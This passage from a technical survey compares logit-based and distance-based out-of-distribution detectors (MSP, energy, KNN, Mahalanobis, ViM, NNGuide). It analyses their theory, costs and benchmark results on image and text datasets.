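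Their explanation supports both kinds of score. In networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs shrank the signal in the later layers, so the networks' constant terms dominated the output. This helps softmax and energy scores. But a growing share of each feature vector also lay outside the directions that the next layer's weights mainly respond to, much as (3, 10) does in the two-class example. A feature distance can pick up that share, but the logits can't.

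### Distance as an estimate of density

Sun and colleagues also offer a statistical justification, which is that the KNN distance measures how densely the training data are packed around a point. Draw a ball around the test feature z that just reaches its k-th neighbour. The ball contains a share k/n of the n training features. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the ID density at z:

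p̂(z) = k / (c · n · rₖ^(m−1))

Here m is the number of features, c is a constant, and the exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A larger distance means a lower density. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the estimate doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues rejected that assumption for their features using a statistical test. On the same CIFAR-10 network, KNN's average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis.

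Low ID density isn't quite the same as being OOD, however. If a fraction ε of the test inputs are OOD, Bayes' rule gives

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) · p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) · p_in(z) + ε · p_out(z)]

The probability that a point z is ID, P(ID | z), depends on p_out, the density of OOD data, which nobody knows in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that OOD data are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the high-density ID region and never appear inside it. They state a theorem that, under this assumption, thresholding the KNN distance gives the same decisions as accepting z whenever the estimated P(ID | z) is at least a chosen level β.

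The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its proof places the edge of the OOD region exactly at the detector's own threshold. Every point that KNN accepts is therefore assumed to lie where there are no OOD data. The theorem shows that KNN is the right rule if OOD data behave this way, but not how many real OOD inputs the detector will miss.

A deeper problem with equating low density and OOD is that density depends on how the data is represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Stretching part of the space lowers the density there, although each point still represents the same input. Under weak conditions, a reversible transformation can even make the density uniform, so that density no longer distinguishes unusual points. Low density in feature space is therefore evidence that an input is OOD only if the network has arranged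 its features in a helpful way, which the density argument can't show.

### Are real OOD data evenly spread?

If OOD features were spread uniformly over all directions, as Sun and colleagues assume, detection would be easy. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every stored feature, which puts it about 1.41 away from them when all vectors are unit-length. KNN's FPR95 on a standard ImageNet network ranges from 11% for textures to 78% for photographs of places, whereas under this assumption it would hardly depend on the OOD dataset. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a finite collection of datasets only approximates their assumption.

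Real OOD features form clusters, and some of these overlap the ID data, as the dogs did with the cats. To look for the same overlap in four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's features to separate ID from OOD. They gave it labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have, yet it still made many errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat its error rate as the lowest that any feature-based method could achieve. That claim is a bit too strong, because KNN isn't linear and could in principle separate features that a linear classifier can't. But a KNN detector is given no OOD examples, so it would be surprising if it did much better.

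Li and colleagues also found that irrelevant features make distance-based detection worse. When they kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions differed between OOD datasets. In one network, the directions chosen for one dataset improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on plants and animals. This matters for stability because a distance that weights all directions equally will suit some OOD datasets better than others, and we can't tell which from the ID data alone. The test used Mahalanobis distance rather than KNN, but KNN has no way of choosing directions either.

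### The dimension problem

Solving the density formula for the distance shows that rₖ is proportional to the density raised to the power −1/(m − 1), so the distance depends only weakly on density when m is large. RoBERTa-base has 768 features, so scaled vectors lie on a surface with 767 dimensions. If the features filled those dimensions, halving the density would lengthen the k-th distance by a factor of 2^(1/767), or 0.09%, and a thousandfold drop in density would lengthen it by only 0.9%. In ten dimensions, halving the density lengthens the distance by 7%, and a thousandfold drop doubles it.

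*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023), written by a team that includes two of the researchers behind KNN, illustrates this problem with 50,000 points scattered at random in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube would need sides of 0.9958 to capture ten of them, so the neighbourhood of a point is almost the whole space. The error in the density estimate includes a term of order (k/n)^(1/m), where k is the neighbour count, n the number of images and m the number of features. With the ImageNet settings (k = 1,000, n ≈ 1.28 million and m = 2,048), that term is 0.997. Its maximum is 1, so the error bound guarantees practically nothing about the estimate's accuracy.

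In high dimensions, a few stored points can also become "hubs", which are among the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many other points. *CORE* (2026) warns that hubs can make OOD inputs look close to ID clusters.

KNN works far better than this would suggest, so the features presumably don't fill the space. Measurements of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally, support that. Work reviewed in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that the final features of trained networks had an intrinsic dimension at least ten times smaller than their nominal one. *Twins* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for the 768-entry features of SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. In 15 dimensions, halving the density lengthens the distance by 4.7%, which is small but usable.

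Low intrinsic dimension also helps for a reason unrelated to density. If the ID features lie on a thin sheet and an OOD feature lies some distance from it, every stored feature is at least that far from the OOD feature, however many dimensions the space has. This is why (3, 10) is far from the training data in the two-class example.

Distance from the sheet probably explains more of KNN's success than density does. If so, KNN should struggle with OOD inputs that land on the sheet, close to the known classes. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports this difficulty with near-OOD data.

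Ghosal and colleagues tried to reduce the dimension directly by training a network to predict each class from only a subset of its features. They then applied KNN as usual. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average FPR95 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%. Because they retrained the network, the gain could come from better features as much as from fewer dimensions. They also found that the subset could be too small or too large. The case for distances therefore depends on the features occupying few enough dimensions for distances to be meaningful, but enough that the network doesn't map unusual inputs onto ordinary ones.

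### Normalisation, k and the size of the store

Sun and colleagues measured how much KNN depends on its settings, using an ImageNet network with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. (They found that KNN did not perform well on the features of a standard classifier.)

Scaling the features to length 1 matters most. It lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, and since the full method has an average FPR95 of 38.5%, the version without scaling must have accepted nearly every OOD image. Two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without scaling the longer ID features can look like the outliers. The drawback is that scaling discards length, which the energy score can reflect. In the two-class example, (0.3, 0) and (3, 0) have the same direction and so the same KNN distance, but their energy scores are 0.74 and 3.00.

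They tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000. The best was 1,000, which their validation procedure had also picked without using the OOD test sets. They then kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced k to 10. FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for MSP. FPR95 barely changed because, in the density formula, the distance depends on k/n, where n is the number of training images, and dividing both numbers by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. Storing all the ImageNet features takes about 10 gigabytes at standard precision, so using a 1% sample greatly reduces the memory the detector needs.

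Contrastive training adds a small extra output with 128 dimensions, and KNN did worse on this output than on the 2,048 features before it, on every OOD dataset. Sun and colleagues think the smaller output has lost information, which is the same argument that supporters of distances make about logits. But capping unusually high activations before measuring distances, as ReAct does, reduced FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%, so the features evidently also retain some information that makes plain distances less effective.

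## The case for logit scores, and for combining the two

The main argument for logit scores is that they use the feature weights the classifier learned from labelled examples. A logit multiplies each feature by its learned weight, so features that help tell the classes apart count much more than the others. KNN instead uses a plain distance, which gives every feature equal weight.

Logits also reflect the length of a feature vector, which KNN discards by scaling all vectors to the same length. A photograph that shows only faint signs of an object might produce a short vector, such as (0.5, 0) in the two-class example. Its MSP is 0.73 and its energy score is 0.81, well below the 0.998 and 3.00 of the ordinary point (3, 0). Scaling makes the two points identical, so both have a KNN distance of 0.034. Without scaling, the short vector would stand out, with a distance of 2.51 against 0.14 for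 the ordinary point. But KNN did so badly without scaling on ImageNet that removing it would probably hurt detection far more than it helped.

Logit scores can also pick out inputs that fall between two classes. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a fox. If the fox's features fall in a narrow gap between the two classes, the top probability is close to 50%. The nearest-neighbour distance may still be small, because every point in a narrow gap is close to training features on one side or the other.

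Logit scores also need little extra computation. The classifier computes its logits anyway, and turning seven of them into an energy score takes seven exponentials and one logarithm. The score doesn't require choosing k or building and protecting a store of training features.

Logit scores, which are weak with few classes, should also improve as the number of classes grows. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*. They fine-tuned a small sentence-embedding model on 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes in 20 Newsgroups and in Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, and used the remaining classes as OOD data. The AUROCs (in %) are averages over five seeds.

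| ID classes | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 25% | 72.8 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50% | 79.5 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 75% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 82.3 |
| Banking77, 25% | 88.0 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| Banking77, 50% | 88.3 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| Banking77, 75% | 89.6 | 90.3 | 92.3 |

As the number of ID classes grows, KNN's lead over energy on 20 Newsgroups shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.0, and then energy moves ahead by 1.7. On Banking77, KNN's lead falls from 4.9 points to 2.0. Adding ID classes also adds training data and leaves fewer OOD classes, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

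### Datasets that favour each family

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses two toy datasets, each with two classes of points in a plane, to show that neither family of scores can be best on every dataset. On both datasets, a linear classifier and a distance-based classifier label every ID test point correctly, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how well either score will detect OOD points.

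In one dataset, the OOD points lie far from the training data and also far from the boundary between the classes. MSP is higher for them than for any ID point, so its AUROC is 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point (KNN with k = 1 and no scaling) separates OOD from ID points perfectly. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and the ID points are spread out, with a few ID outliers right next to the OOD points. There, MSP has an AUROC of 100% and the distance only 32.5%, which is worse than chance. A larger k would probably improve the distance's result somewhat, because a few nearby outliers would no longer be enough to give an OOD point a small distance.

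They then tested real detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets, using the same architecture and training procedure. Two of the detectors, MSP and ODIN, use the softmax output. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing MSP. The other two, Mahalanobis and their own method, POD, measure distance. The table shows the number of pairs on which each distance method had the higher AUROC.

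| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. With all the training data, the distance methods won most of the time, so the real-data results are less evenly split than the toy ones. The ranking changed with less training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the collapse of Mahalanobis to its covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because POD has no covariance matrix and lost just as many of its wins over ODIN. Perhaps features learned from little data are less suited to measuring distances.

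Neither distance method was KNN, which appeared a year later. POD looks similar, since it compares a test feature with individual training features, but it averages the squared distances within each class and takes the smallest average. For a class with mean μ,

average of ‖z − zⱼ‖² = ‖z − μ‖² + average of ‖zⱼ − μ‖²

so POD really measures the distance to a class mean, plus a constant for how spread out the class is. The 16 pairs therefore show that the winner can change with the data, but they don't say how often KNN would win.

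### Unusual, uncertain and out-of-distribution

Li and colleagues argue that both families share a problem more basic than which one is better, because neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. They think no better formula for the score will fix this, because classifiers have no reason to learn what separates their known classes from everything else.

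Their dog and cat experiment showed the problem for distances, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. They found the same problem with logits. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for the dogs were distributed almost exactly like those for real trucks.

ID inputs can also be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one of the 1,000 labels is correct, and the classifier's uncertainty is well above average. Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, and the AUROC was only around 60%. The opposite error occurs with photographs of striped textures. ImageNet classifiers are about as confident on them as on ID images, and detection is close to chance.

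These are hand-picked cases, but the overall figures are poor too. Across 14 image networks and three OOD datasets, MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%, and the energy score's was also above 60%. A test on text used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With sentence pairs based on image captions as OOD data, MSP and energy had FPR95 values of about 95%, which is what a random score would get. But the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so accepting them would be correct under the convention that counts a blurry dog as ID. A second OOD set, made from questions and Wikipedia text, does need a different kind of label. FPR95 was also high there, although the paper's text gives it as above 92% and its table as between 83% and 88%.

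Gulati and colleagues give an example in which the label "OOD" is doubtful. One of their ID classes is a newsgroup for items for sale, and posts from the medicine newsgroup count as OOD. Their detector gave a lower OOD score to a medicine-group post advertising second-hand amplifier boards (0.20) than to a for-sale post about unwanted beekeeping equipment (0.44). This is a mistake by the dataset's labels, but both posts are adverts.

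The mismatch that Li and colleagues describe is real, but logit scores can still be useful. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score's FPR95 fell from 77.8% with a standard ResNet-50 to 46.9% with the largest network they tried, so a poor proxy can become a better one when the features improve. Every detector has to rely on some proxy because nobody knows the density of OOD data in advance, but we can compare which inputs each proxy gets wrong.

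### What irrelevant dimensions do to a distance

Distances are weak when most features are irrelevant. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent dimensions, as many as RoBERTa-base, and ID data are normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs differ only in one dimension, where they are shifted by five standard deviations. A score based on that dimension alone would detect them almost perfectly.

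A squared distance sums the squared differences across all 768 dimensions. Between two random ID points, it averages 2 × 768 = 1,536, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 768), or about 78. The shift adds 5² = 25 on average, about a third of that standard deviation, so a detector using one such distance would have an AUROC of 59%. Averaging over many stored points reduces the standard deviation to 39 and raises the AUROC to about 67%. Scaling the features to length 1 would lower the AUROC to 50%, because these ID features point equally in all directions, which leaves no direction unusual.

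Defenders of distances reply that trained networks don't look like this, because training compresses the dimensions the task doesn't need. If the other 767 dimensions had a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than 1, the squared distance would vary by only 2.9, and an extra 25 would be obvious.

The reply holds only for OOD inputs that differ in a dimension the network has kept. A shift of five standard deviations in a compressed dimension is only 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared distance, too little to distinguish from noise. Compression therefore helps distances most with inputs that are unusual in task-relevant ways, which are also the inputs that logit scores have the best chance of detecting.

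Results from Li and colleagues allow a partial test of whether compression helps detection. Mahalanobis distance undoes the compression by dividing each direction by its spread. When they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step. This suggests that compression helps, as long as the distance doesn't undo it.

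However, Mahalanobis gained over 10 points on trained networks when it used only the most useful directions. Even with the largest networks, this version clearly beat the best of six ordinary detectors. So training doesn't entirely remove the problem of irrelevant features. But Mahalanobis distance undoes compression, so its gain probably overstates how much those features hurt KNN. Running KNN on the selected directions would measure the effect directly.

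High dimensions also produce hubs, the stored points that are neighbours of very many inputs, and the reason lies in the formula for the squared distance between a test feature x and a stored feature y:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y

A short y has a smaller squared distance to every test input. In the 768-dimensional example, ‖y‖² has a standard deviation of 39, so a stored feature three standard deviations below the average gets a reduction of about 118. The last term, which depends on how well the two vectors match, has a standard deviation of only about 55. Being close to such a short neighbour is therefore weak evidence that an input is ID. Scaling to length 1 removes the effect of length, but a stored feature that points close to the average direction can still become a hub. A larger k makes the score less dependent on any single hub.

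### The costs of a reference set

Storing the features of the text benchmark's 66,223 headlines takes about 200 megabytes at standard precision, nearly half as much as the model itself. A billion texts would need about three terabytes. Search time also grows if the detector compares each input with every stored feature. Sun and colleagues respond that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, and their 1% sample of ImageNet worked nearly as well as the full set. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that KNN took 258 seconds to process five OOD datasets in ImageNet timings, while ViM took 54. Memory and speed seem like solvable problems for most uses.

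The comparison is less clear when the training data is contaminated. If a batch of spam has slipped in, KNN will accept similar spam, provided at least k of the stored spam messages lie close together. The classifier learned from the same spam, so logit scores can be affected too, but they depend less directly on any one example. With KNN, however, someone who finds the spam can delete it from the stored examples without retraining anything.

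Even clean data contain features that distort distances. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that training features with extreme values can lie closer to near-OOD images than to ID test images. Limiting each stored value to a range around the mean lowered KNN's FPR95 on photographs of plants and animals by 5.65 points.

A store also holds one vector for each training record. If the records are medical notes, the vectors may reveal something about the patients, and an organisation would be unwise to treat them as anonymous just because people can't read them. Deleting a patient's record means deleting the vector too. An attacker who obtains the store knows which vectors to aim for, since any input whose features land close to enough of them will pass as ID. Attackers can also fool logit scores. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which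 researchers altered images until they resembled nothing in the training data, yet the classifier stayed confident.

Compression deals with some of these problems. Gulati and colleagues replace the stored features with a smaller set of cluster centres. In their soft clustering, each training feature belongs to several centres, with non-negative weights, instead of to just one as in ordinary clustering. The algorithm adjusts the centres until weighted sums of them reproduce the training features as closely as possible. The score for a new input measures how badly the nearest centres reproduce its features.

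Replacing 15,000 training features with 2,000 centres on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, cut storage by 87% and search time from 7.0 seconds to 0.6. AUROC rose slightly, from 97.9% for KNN to 98.2%, while energy reached 97.1%. On a quarter of the 20 Newsgroups classes, a version that discards rarely used centres kept fewer than 100 and still performed about as well.

They compared their method with KNN on the full training set, but not with KNN on a random sample of the same size. A 1% sample did well on ImageNet, so random sampling might achieve some of the saving without clustering. Centres that average many records should also reveal less about each one, but a centre built from only a few records could still lie close to them.

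### When adding two scores helps

In the two-class example, logit scores miss the input (3, 10) and KNN misses (0.5, 0). Because the two kinds of score fail on different inputs, a third option is to use them together.

Combining the two scores helps more when their errors are more independent. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 80%, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width for ID and OOD inputs. If their errors are independent, adding the scores gives an AUROC of 88%. If they always make the same errors, the AUROC stays at 80%. If one score is useless on some OOD dataset, with an AUROC of 50%, adding it to the good one lowers the AUROC from 80% to 72%.

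That last case matters for stability because it shows that combining the scores can improve the worst case even when it lowers the best one. Using the better score alone gives 80%, but somebody who doesn't know which one that is risks getting 50%. The sum avoids that risk, though its result is eight points lower than the better score's.

### ViM: energy minus a residual

ViM, the hybrid in the text benchmark, adds an imaginary extra class for OOD inputs. Wang and colleagues construct its logit as follows:

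1. Shift the feature space so that the constants bᵢ disappear from the logits.
2. Find the D directions that capture most of the training features. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 directions when there are more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise.
3. For a new input, take the part of its feature vector outside those directions and measure its length, r(x). They call this part the residual.
4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the extra logit is on average as large as the top logit on training data.
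5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the extra one. The OOD score is the probability of the extra class:

ViM(x) = exp(α r(x)) / [Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) + exp(α r(x))]

The formula looks complicated, but it ranks inputs in the same order as a simple difference. Reversed so that higher values are more ID-like, it is

energy score(x) − α r(x)

ViM is therefore the energy score with a penalty for features outside the usual directions. It needs no store, only those directions and α.

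The combination worked well on BiT, an image network trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs in %.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Plants and animals | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Images selected to fool classifiers (ImageNet-O) | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |

ViM beats both of its parts on every dataset, which is good evidence that their errors differ. The gain over the better part ranges from 1.2 to 6.7 points. Two other detectors did better than ViM on plants and animals, and Wang and colleagues suspect the reason is that those images have the smallest residuals of the four datasets. They also found that changing α easily improves results on some OOD datasets but rarely on all. ViM uses the same α for every kind of shift, which may partly explain why it led on every semantic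 pair in the text benchmark but fell below MSP on long reviews.

### NNGuide: energy multiplied by similarity

NNGuide, short for nearest-neighbour guidance, keeps the neighbours. Park and colleagues multiply the energy score by a guidance term:

NNGuide(x) = energy score(x) × G(x)

G(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z)

Here z is the test feature, zᵢ is a stored feature, sᵢ is the energy score of its training example, and cos(zᵢ, z) is the cosine of the angle between the two features. The sum runs over the k stored features with the largest values of sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z). A stored example therefore gets more weight if the classifier gave it a high energy score, which reduces the influence of odd training examples. Park and colleagues store 1% of the training set and use k = 10.

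The two hybrids behave differently in the two-class example. In the table, the left-hand training features mirror the right-hand ones, k is 2, and the horizontal axis is ViM's single main direction, which makes α 22.5. Higher values are more ID-like in every column except KNN.

| Input | Energy | KNN distance | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), ordinary | 3.00 | 0.034 | 3.00 | 9.15 |
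| (3, 0.2), a training feature | 3.00 | 0.034 | −1.50 | 9.16 |
| (0.5, 0), weak signal | 0.81 | 0.034 | 0.81 | 2.48 |
| (3, 10), unusual direction | 3.00 | 1.17 | −222 | 3.06 |

NNGuide gives both unusual inputs much lower scores than the ordinary ones. ViM easily detects (3, 10), but it scores the weak input as more ID-like than a real training feature, because the penalty for a small, harmless residual outweighs the difference in energy. This case is extreme because only one direction is left for the residual. With hundreds of such directions, residual lengths should vary less between ID inputs.

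On ImageNet, NNGuide had a lower average FPR95 than both energy and KNN on all four networks that Park and colleagues tested. With ResNet-50, the average was 27.8% for NNGuide, 40.0% for energy and 42.7% for KNN. Multiplying the energy score by the KNN similarity gave 33.5%, so this simple combination achieved about half of NNGuide's gain over energy. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, NNGuide improved on energy by less than two points (64.6% against 66.3%). Park and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a weaker classifier and poorer features.

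They also replaced the ID test images with ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but newly collected photographs. This makes detection harder because the detector may flag the new ID images as OOD. On three of the four networks, energy's FPR95 rose by 4.7 to 8.6 points and KNN's by 1.8 to 3.5. On the fourth, where energy's FPR95 was already 88.7%, both rose by about a point. KNN was therefore steadier under this mild change in the ID data, but its FPR95 was still higher than energy's on two of those networks, though only slightly on one.

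### Does NNGuide give up far-OOD performance?

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* objects that NNGuide improves near-OOD detection at the expense of far-OOD detection. Its results with ResNet-50 on ImageNet fit that description. On plants and animals, which the paper counts as near-OOD, NNGuide reduced KNN's FPR95 from 30.4% to 12.2%. On textures, its far-OOD dataset, FPR95 rose from 15.6% to 24.7%. Energy had an FPR95 of 39.4% on textures, so multiplying by it made a good distance score worse, much as adding a useless score lowered the AUROC from 80% to 72% in the earlier example. Averaged over five datasets, NNGuide still had a much lower FPR95 than KNN (27.9% against 38.9%).

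NNGuide doesn't always do worse than KNN on textures, however. In the experiments that introduced it, it also did worse with ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but it did better with the other two networks, a vision transformer (39.3% against 51.2%) and RegNet (17.0% against 28.3%). The objection therefore holds for some networks, including ResNet-50, which is one of the most widely used.

A newer hybrid, *Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026), applies the same idea to individual pixels to detect unfamiliar objects in driving scenes. It puts energy and a geometric score on a common scale and takes a weighted average. The geometric score measures how much of a pixel's feature vector lies along the main directions of the ID features. The combined score had an AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 82.8% for the geometric score alone and 81.7% for energy alone. This is a useful gain for very little extra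 computation, but it was measured on only one small dataset.

Li and colleagues are more sceptical of hybrids. They standardised MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, added them, and tested the sum on several ImageNet networks. The sum improved the detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat simpler methods. Changing the weights of the two scores wouldn't help with inputs like the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats, because the logits come from the same features.

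## Do the results hold across datasets?

In the 2023 text benchmark, KNN had a higher AUROC than the energy score in every comparison, and its results varied less across datasets. Sun and colleagues, who introduced KNN, reported a counterexample when they compared the scores on a ResNet-50 after standard training on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in %, where lower is better.

| OOD photographs | MSP | Energy | KNN |
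|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.8 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Places (Places365) | 74.0 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Textures | 68.0 | 53.7 | 10.9 |
| Average | 67.0 | 58.4 | 54.7 |
| Gap between best and worst | 19.0 | 11.2 | 67.3 |

KNN has the best average, but only because of its result on the textures. On the other three sets, it accepts 68.9% of the OOD images on average, against 60.0% for energy. Its results span 67 points, against 11 for energy. By AUROC, energy has the better average (86.2% against 84.4%), and its spread is again much smaller (7 points against 23).

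Energy's spread is small partly because it does badly on every dataset, accepting more than half of the OOD images in each. But its worst case is also 13 points better than KNN's, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

The result reverses on CIFAR-10 in the same paper. Across five OOD sets, KNN's FPR95 ranges from 18.5% to 47.8% and energy's from 10.2% to 55.2%, so KNN varies less and has a lower worst-case FPR95. The Mahalanobis distance, which is also a distance score, varies far more than either on the same network, from 6.0% to 83.5%.

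### From ten classes to a thousand

Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors on four image classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5. They used a ResNet-18 each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and a ResNet-50 for full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K). The table gives AUROCs in %, averaged over the OOD datasets in each group.

| Training data | OOD group | MSP | Energy | KNN |
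|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0 | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

KNN beats energy on all four far-OOD groups. On near-OOD data, it leads by three points with ten classes but trails by 0.9 points with 200 and 4.8 points with 1,000. KNN has both the highest and the lowest score in the table, so it is again less stable than energy, both in the spread of its scores and in its worst case.

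KNN's 0.7-point far-OOD lead on ImageNet-1K probably comes from one dataset, textures. The far-OOD score is an average over textures, plants and a varied set of photographs. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, KNN led energy on textures by 11 points of AUROC. If its lead on textures is similar here, it must trail on average across the other two datasets.

The choice of OOD data can change KNN's ranking a lot. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, list the two best detectors in each comparison from the first version of OpenOOD, published in 2022. KNN came first on near-OOD data for ImageNet, with an AUROC of 80.8%. In version 1.5, which also uses a ResNet-50, it scores 71.1% and falls behind plain MSP. The near-OOD data changed between the two versions, since one of the two current sets, NINCO, dates from 2023. On near-OOD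 data for CIFAR-100, the two best detectors in the first version were both logit-based.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no detector is best everywhere, and that methods that do very well on small datasets, including KNN, show no clear advantage on large ones. The table supports this for near-OOD data, but for far-OOD data the advantage shrinks on large datasets without disappearing.

### Almonds, wheat and a blue background

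Feature-based detectors do much better on a recent industrial dataset. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed 3.1 million small objects as they fell through a prototype sorting machine, always against the same blue background. They trained classifiers on four tasks: classifying 7 classes of almond, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 foods. Near-OOD inputs are other foods, and far-OOD inputs are objects such as glass and stones. An "extreme" group contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar collections, and a synthetic group simulates camera faults and corrupted data.

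They ran 22 detectors on two architectures with three seeds each. The table gives AUROCs in %, averaged over all tasks, architectures and seeds.

| OOD group | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 79.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| Far | 85.9 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Extreme | 81.0 | 69.3 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic | 77.7 | 69.3 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 99.9 |

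KNN beats MSP and energy in every group, but the best feature method is GRAM, which doesn't use neighbours. GRAM checks whether activations in the network's intermediate layers are correlated as they usually are on training data. KNN comes third by average AUROC, behind GRAM and ViM. With a stricter threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, it drops to sixth and accepts 49% of OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues recommend this threshold because throwing away 5% of its good almonds would be too expensive for a food processor.

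Energy performs worst on the inputs that a person would find easiest. It is worse at detecting landscape photographs than unfamiliar grains, so logit scores don't always work well on "far" data.

The results also vary between tasks, architectures and seeds, and whether KNN varies less than energy depends on the OOD group. The standard deviation of AUROC on the extreme group is 5.0 points for KNN and 30.9 for energy. On far-OOD data, it is 4.0 for KNN and 10.0 for energy. But on near-OOD data, KNN varies more than energy (11.1 points against 7.3), and MSP varies least (5.0).

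Krumpl and colleagues credit the structure of their data. The images have one background and little variation in lighting, so images of the same class should produce similar features, which makes distances between features more informative. They measured the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within each class as 3.67 on their data and 1.31 on ImageNet.

This explanation is plausible, but that measurement doesn't support it very well. The measurement comes from the 324-food task, the only one where KNN lost its advantage over the strongest logit-based methods. On that task, detectors that adjust the activations before computing an energy score, such as ReAct, overtook KNN, ViM and Mahalanobis. The two ratios also come from different networks (a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50), so the images may not explain all of the difference.

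### When another distance wins

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) separates KNN even more clearly from other distance scores. Its OOD images come from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these, with a third for disagreements. They had an AI-generated description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes to help. They kept an image only if they could name what it showed and the name lay outside ImageNet's classes. One example is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Of the 2,597 images, 655 passed, 962 showed an ImageNet class after all, and the rest were too ambiguous.

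They tested 21 detectors on eight networks. These are averages over the eight, in %.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| KNN | 82.0 | 69.7 |
| Cosine similarity to the class mean | 74.9 | 77.0 |
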